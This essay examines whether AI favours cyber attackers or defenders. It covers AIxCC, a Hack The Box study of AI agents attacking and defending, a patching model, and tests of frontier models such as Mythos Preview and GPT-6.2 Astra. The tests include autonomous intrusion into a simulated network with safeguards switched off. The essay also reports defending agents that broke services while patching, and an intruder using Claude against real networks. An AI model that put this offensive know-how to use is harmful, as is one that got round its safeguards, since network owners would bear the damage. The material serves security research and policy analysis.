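Schneier's 2018 argument was about AI replacing human work, and AI has since replaced some of the work he had in mind. A *Computing* article that a reader quoted beneath Schneier's July essay reported that Microsoft, CrowdStrike and other vendors were using AI agents to sort alerts, investigate incidents and even take the first steps in response. It added that without lasting memory, many of these systems were not truly learning. In 2018, Schneier had also hoped that AI would be able to learn from one incident and apply the lesson elsewhere.

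AI has made the most obvious progress in finding flaws. Schneier reported in May that Mozilla had used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and had fixed them. But Mozilla controls Firefox's code and can send updates to its users. Other fixes have been slower. The blogger profserious noted in *The 'Mythos Moment'* that, as Anthropic acknowledged, fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were patched. Some of the rest may have been reported only recently, and vendors need time to deal with any report.

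In 2021 Cary judged that automated tools were not trustworthy enough to patch software by themselves. AI now writes better patches, but some devices cannot be patched at all, and large organizations still have to test patches before installing them. Schneier suggested that AI could speed up this testing by running it on a simulated copy of the system. A reader replied that in fields with strict safety rules, a fix must go through a long approval process before anyone can install it. Better AI would not shorten that process unless regulators changed the rules, which the reader expected to take years.

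Schneier was right that defense depends heavily on people, but automation has not yet helped defenders as much as he hoped. AI now does much of the work of finding flaws for both attackers and defenders. But only defenders have to test a patch, get it approved and install it everywhere, and people still do much of this.

The delay will probably do the most harm to organizations with the weakest security. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), many of them have spent little on security because they assumed attackers had no good reason to target them. Cheaper attacks undermine that assumption, and better defensive AI helps these organizations only to a limited extent. They may eventually spend more, but probably only after attacks have caused them substantial damage.

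## How the contest is used in assessments of frontier AI

By the mid-2020s, writers on AI and security were citing the 2016 contest mainly to show how much the technology had advanced. Schneier and his co-authors cited it briefly for this purpose in 2025. David Brumley discussed it at more length in a 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon, which the security company Bugcrowd published on its blog. He called the contest "the baseline" before discussing the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) and then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He concluded that AI had gone from possibly helping attackers to actually helping them.

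Brumley, who led the winning team in 2016, has a commercial interest in the subject. Mayhem is now a Bugcrowd product, and the post ends by advertising another, an AI agent that tests customers' security by attacking it. But he makes only a modest claim for the contest, that it matters as a proof of concept and not for how well the machines performed.

The contest is less useful as a baseline in the stricter sense, because none of the later results in the lecture comes from running a new system on the 2016 programs. Those results show that AI can do things the 2016 machines could not, but they don't give a rate of improvement. Brumley gives a rate only for two Anthropic models released close together. He says the newer one wrote working exploits at "nearly 100 times" the rate of the older one, but his own figures, 72.4 percent and 4.4 percent, give a ratio of about 16.

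### What AIxCC tested

AIxCC is the closest thing to a rerun of the 2016 contest, and *SoK*, a study co-written by the leader of the winning team, calls it a "spiritual successor". In 2025, as in 2016, seven systems reached the final and worked without human help. They had about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers gave the systems the source code of real open-source programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl, in which they had planted flaws, whereas the 2016 machines had worked on small binaries written for the game.

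Each system ran on an isolated network and sent its work to the organizers, and the systems did not attack one another. To prove a flaw, a system only had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave, which is much easier than taking over a program or stealing its data, which counted in 2016. A proof earned one or two points, depending on how early it arrived, and a working patch earned three to six. Brumley says that patches counted as much as exploits, but they counted for more. Systems also earned points for judging whether automated bug reports were correct and for matching each flaw with its patch. The teams' work interacted only when the organizers tested every patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found.

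In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), program manager Andrew Carney said the AI Cyber Challenge emphasized patching because plenty of people were already working on finding flaws automatically, and the gap was in fixing them. That is a sensible aim for a defense program, but, as in 2016, the scores partly reflect what DARPA chose to reward.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which does not mention the 2016 contest, the results were:

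| Type of flaw | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the organizers (63 in total) | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws nobody had planted | 18 | 11 |

The 54 are flaws the organizers planted, not discoveries in the world's software. The podcast's host called them "novel", which is true in the sense that the organizers had written them for the contest, so no language model could have seen them in training. Most imitated older flaws, though *SoK* notes that a few were genuine ones the organizers had come across while preparing. The 18 in the second row are better evidence of what the systems could do for real users, although the maintainers of one program found and fixed one of them at about the same time. All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, according to the results slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The systems also found six real flaws in C programs but patched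 none of them.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but a task could be as small as judging one bug report correctly. Together, the teams spent about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The cost per flaw is too high as an estimate for a single system, because several teams often worked on the same flaw. It also excludes two years of development.

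The ranking reflects reliability as much as skill. Team Atlanta built most of its lead after the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. *SoK* found that an ordinary fuzzer could have found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It estimated that a system applying standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three, much as an idle system would have in 2016.

Still, Tyler Nighswander, who was on the winning team in 2016 and came third in 2025 with the company Theori, described the change since 2016 to DARPA as "a massive shift in what I think is possible". The Theori team was most surprised to find real flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about.

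DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and one team also released a version that runs on a laptop. DARPA presented the open-source release as a way to help defenders. Brumley pointed out that attackers can download the same code. However, if a system is designed to stop once it finds a crash, attackers still have to turn that crash into an exploit.

### Three forecasts from 2025

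AIxCC could not settle who gains more from AI, and researchers studying the question that year disagreed. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would change each. For example, defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, but they also have to keep everything running and get changes approved, while attackers can choose whom to strike and when. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there was no single answer.

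Lohn also doubted that there is a single balance to measure. People use the term for relative spending, the damage attacks do, the influence a country gains from the threat of attack, and the inconvenience of security measures. Even spending is hard to compare, since published cost estimates for attacks differ by a factor of a million. Lohn did not mention the 2016 contest when he introduced the question or defined the balance.

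In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more worried about attackers. He thought AI had helped defenders more until then, but gave three reasons why this might change. The first is the cost of running the best models. If a thorough search of one system costs $1,000, a company with 500 systems would have to spend $500,000 to check them all, while an attacker could spend $1,000 to search just one. This applies most to software and networks unique to one organization, because the maker of a widely used program can search it once for all its customers.

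Withers's second reason is that AI could carry out whole attacks at machine speed. He thought cyberattacks had played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly because sophisticated ones take months to plan. The third is that AI's unreliability is less of a problem for attackers than for defenders, especially for attackers who don't mind collateral damage. He did not think these reasons made an advantage for attackers inevitable. He mentions the 2016 contest as the apparent inspiration for Chinese programs to automate hacking, and does not use it as evidence about the offense–defense balance.

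A third group expected attackers to gain first and defenders perhaps later. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed published research and reports of real attacks. They found that criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, while most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations. Defenders were using AI to detect threats but not much to fix flaws. The finding about software attacks was soon out of date. By that autumn, Schneier and his co-authors had described an intruder using Claude to break into networks. Guo and colleagues mention AIxCC in their introduction but not the 2016 contest.

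Forecasts of this kind rest partly on the points that attackers need only one flaw and that patches arrive slowly. They also rest on attackers being able to tolerate more failure than defenders. An attacker whose AI fails nine times out of ten can run it again, but a defender whose patches fail that often will break the service they are meant to protect. This difference will shrink if AI gets more reliable, whereas slow patching might persist.

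### Attack and defense in the same match

In *Cybersecurity AI*, published in October 2025, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to test these claims directly. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, each between two AI teams. Every team had one agent to attack and one to defend, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The two teams in a match received identical, vulnerable Linux machines. The defending agent had administrator access to its own team's machine, while the attacking agent got only the network address of the rival's. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points when their services went down.

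The paper does not name the 2016 contest in its main text, but the setup is closer to it than AIxCC was. The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role:

| What counted as success | Teams that succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: broke into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defense: also kept services fully running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: also had no break-in | 7 | 15.2% |

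Defenders did significantly better than attackers under the loosest definition of success (p = 0.019), but the difference was no longer significant when defenders also had to keep services running (p = 0.81). Agents that found and fixed a flaw often broke something by changing unrelated settings, such as those for remote login.

Balassone and colleagues describe the stricter comparisons as showing near-parity and as evidence against an inherent advantage for attackers, but 46 results are too few to support that conclusion. In the comparison that required working services, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. With the strictest definition of defense, it runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The data are therefore compatible with a large advantage for attackers. The two teams in each match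 also shared a type of machine, so the results are less informative than 46 separate trials would be.

The rates also measure different tasks. Patching one flaw doesn't secure a machine that has three, and a defender could be credited with preventing a break-in when the attacker had run out of time. Twelve matches were draws, most often because neither team captured anything. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully autonomous. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt that software. The paper's most useful finding is that the defenders' success rate fell from 54 percent to 24 percent when a patch had to leave the service working.

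### Why the same tool can help either side

Brumley argued in his lecture that the same AI can exploit flaws or fix them, so whoever searches first gets the advantage. A simple model, with numbers made up for illustration, shows that the outcome also depends on how many machines get the patches.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share x of them, independently of each other. Defenders patch every flaw they find, and their patches reach a share r of the machines that run the program. Attackers then know of 100x flaws. Defenders have found a share x of those too and closed them on a share r of the machines, so on average each flaw known to attackers still works on a share 1 − rx of machines. Counting each flaw by the share of machines still exposed, attackers have

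usable flaws = 100x(1 − rx)

| Share each side finds (x) | Patches reach every machine (r = 1) | Patches reach half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |

When patches reach every machine, better tools help attackers at first, because both sides find more flaws but rarely the same ones. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, defenders have found most of what attackers find, and the number of flaws attackers can use falls. In general, the peak comes at x = 1/(2r), where x is the share of flaws each side finds and r is the share of machines that patches reach. If patches reach half the machines or fewer, there is no peak before x = 1, and every improvement in the tools gives attackers more to use.

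The first column resembles a 2019 argument by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarizes it as saying that when both sides invest more, attackers tend to benefit if overall investment is low and defenders if it is high. When investment is low, defenders have probably missed any particular flaw that an attacker finds. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so with enough investment defenders could find them all. Better AI works like more investment because it lets each side search more for the same money.

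The argument assumes that defenders invest and that their fixes get installed. *Uplifted Attackers* cites a UK government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A company's policy is a poor measure of how many machines are patched, but if r were 0.32 in the first two weeks, attackers in the model would have about 64 usable flaws at x = 0.9. As more people installed the patches, r would rise and the number of usable flaws would fall. This is one way better AI could favor attackers soon after flaws are discovered and defenders later.

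The model leaves out much, including the flaws that new code introduces. It also assumes that the two sides search independently. If similar AI systems led both sides to exactly the same flaws, attackers would have nothing left when patches reached every machine, but they would still have 45 at x = 0.9 when patches reached half.

### What frontier models can do in late 2026

In the model's terms, x has risen quickly. Brumley's figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos Preview tried to write exploits for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and succeeded in 72.4 percent of trials. The tests used a standalone version of that component, so the exploits didn't have to escape the sandbox that contains a web page in the full browser. Even so, the component is real software, unlike anything in the 2016 final. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview found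 a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, which had survived years of fuzzing and expert review. Brumley puts the cost of finding the OpenBSD flaw at under $50, but he does not say whether that includes searches that found nothing.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into whole simulated networks. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a much harder test on a new network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no way in planted by its designers. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building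 the network with the security firm SpecterOps.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. AISI measured the advance from April 2026, not from the 2016 contest. In response, the NCSC, Britain's cyber defense agency, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

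AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. Safeguards matter less for models that anyone can download and modify. In a separate comparison, AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Early access to a closed model may therefore give defenders a lead of only months, though that could still be valuable if they use the time. In the illustration above, if defenders find 90 percent of the flaws and attackers find 50 percent, attackers have 5 usable flaws when patches reach every machine and 27.5 when patches reach half.

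Zero Energy is strong evidence about attack, but the only defenses it tested were controls put in place beforehand. No security team was watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which might have given a team time to notice the intruder and cut it off. The test also had no AI defender to look for weaknesses before the attack or respond during it. The $168 is therefore the cost of attacking an unwatched network, and the test produced no comparable figure for defense.
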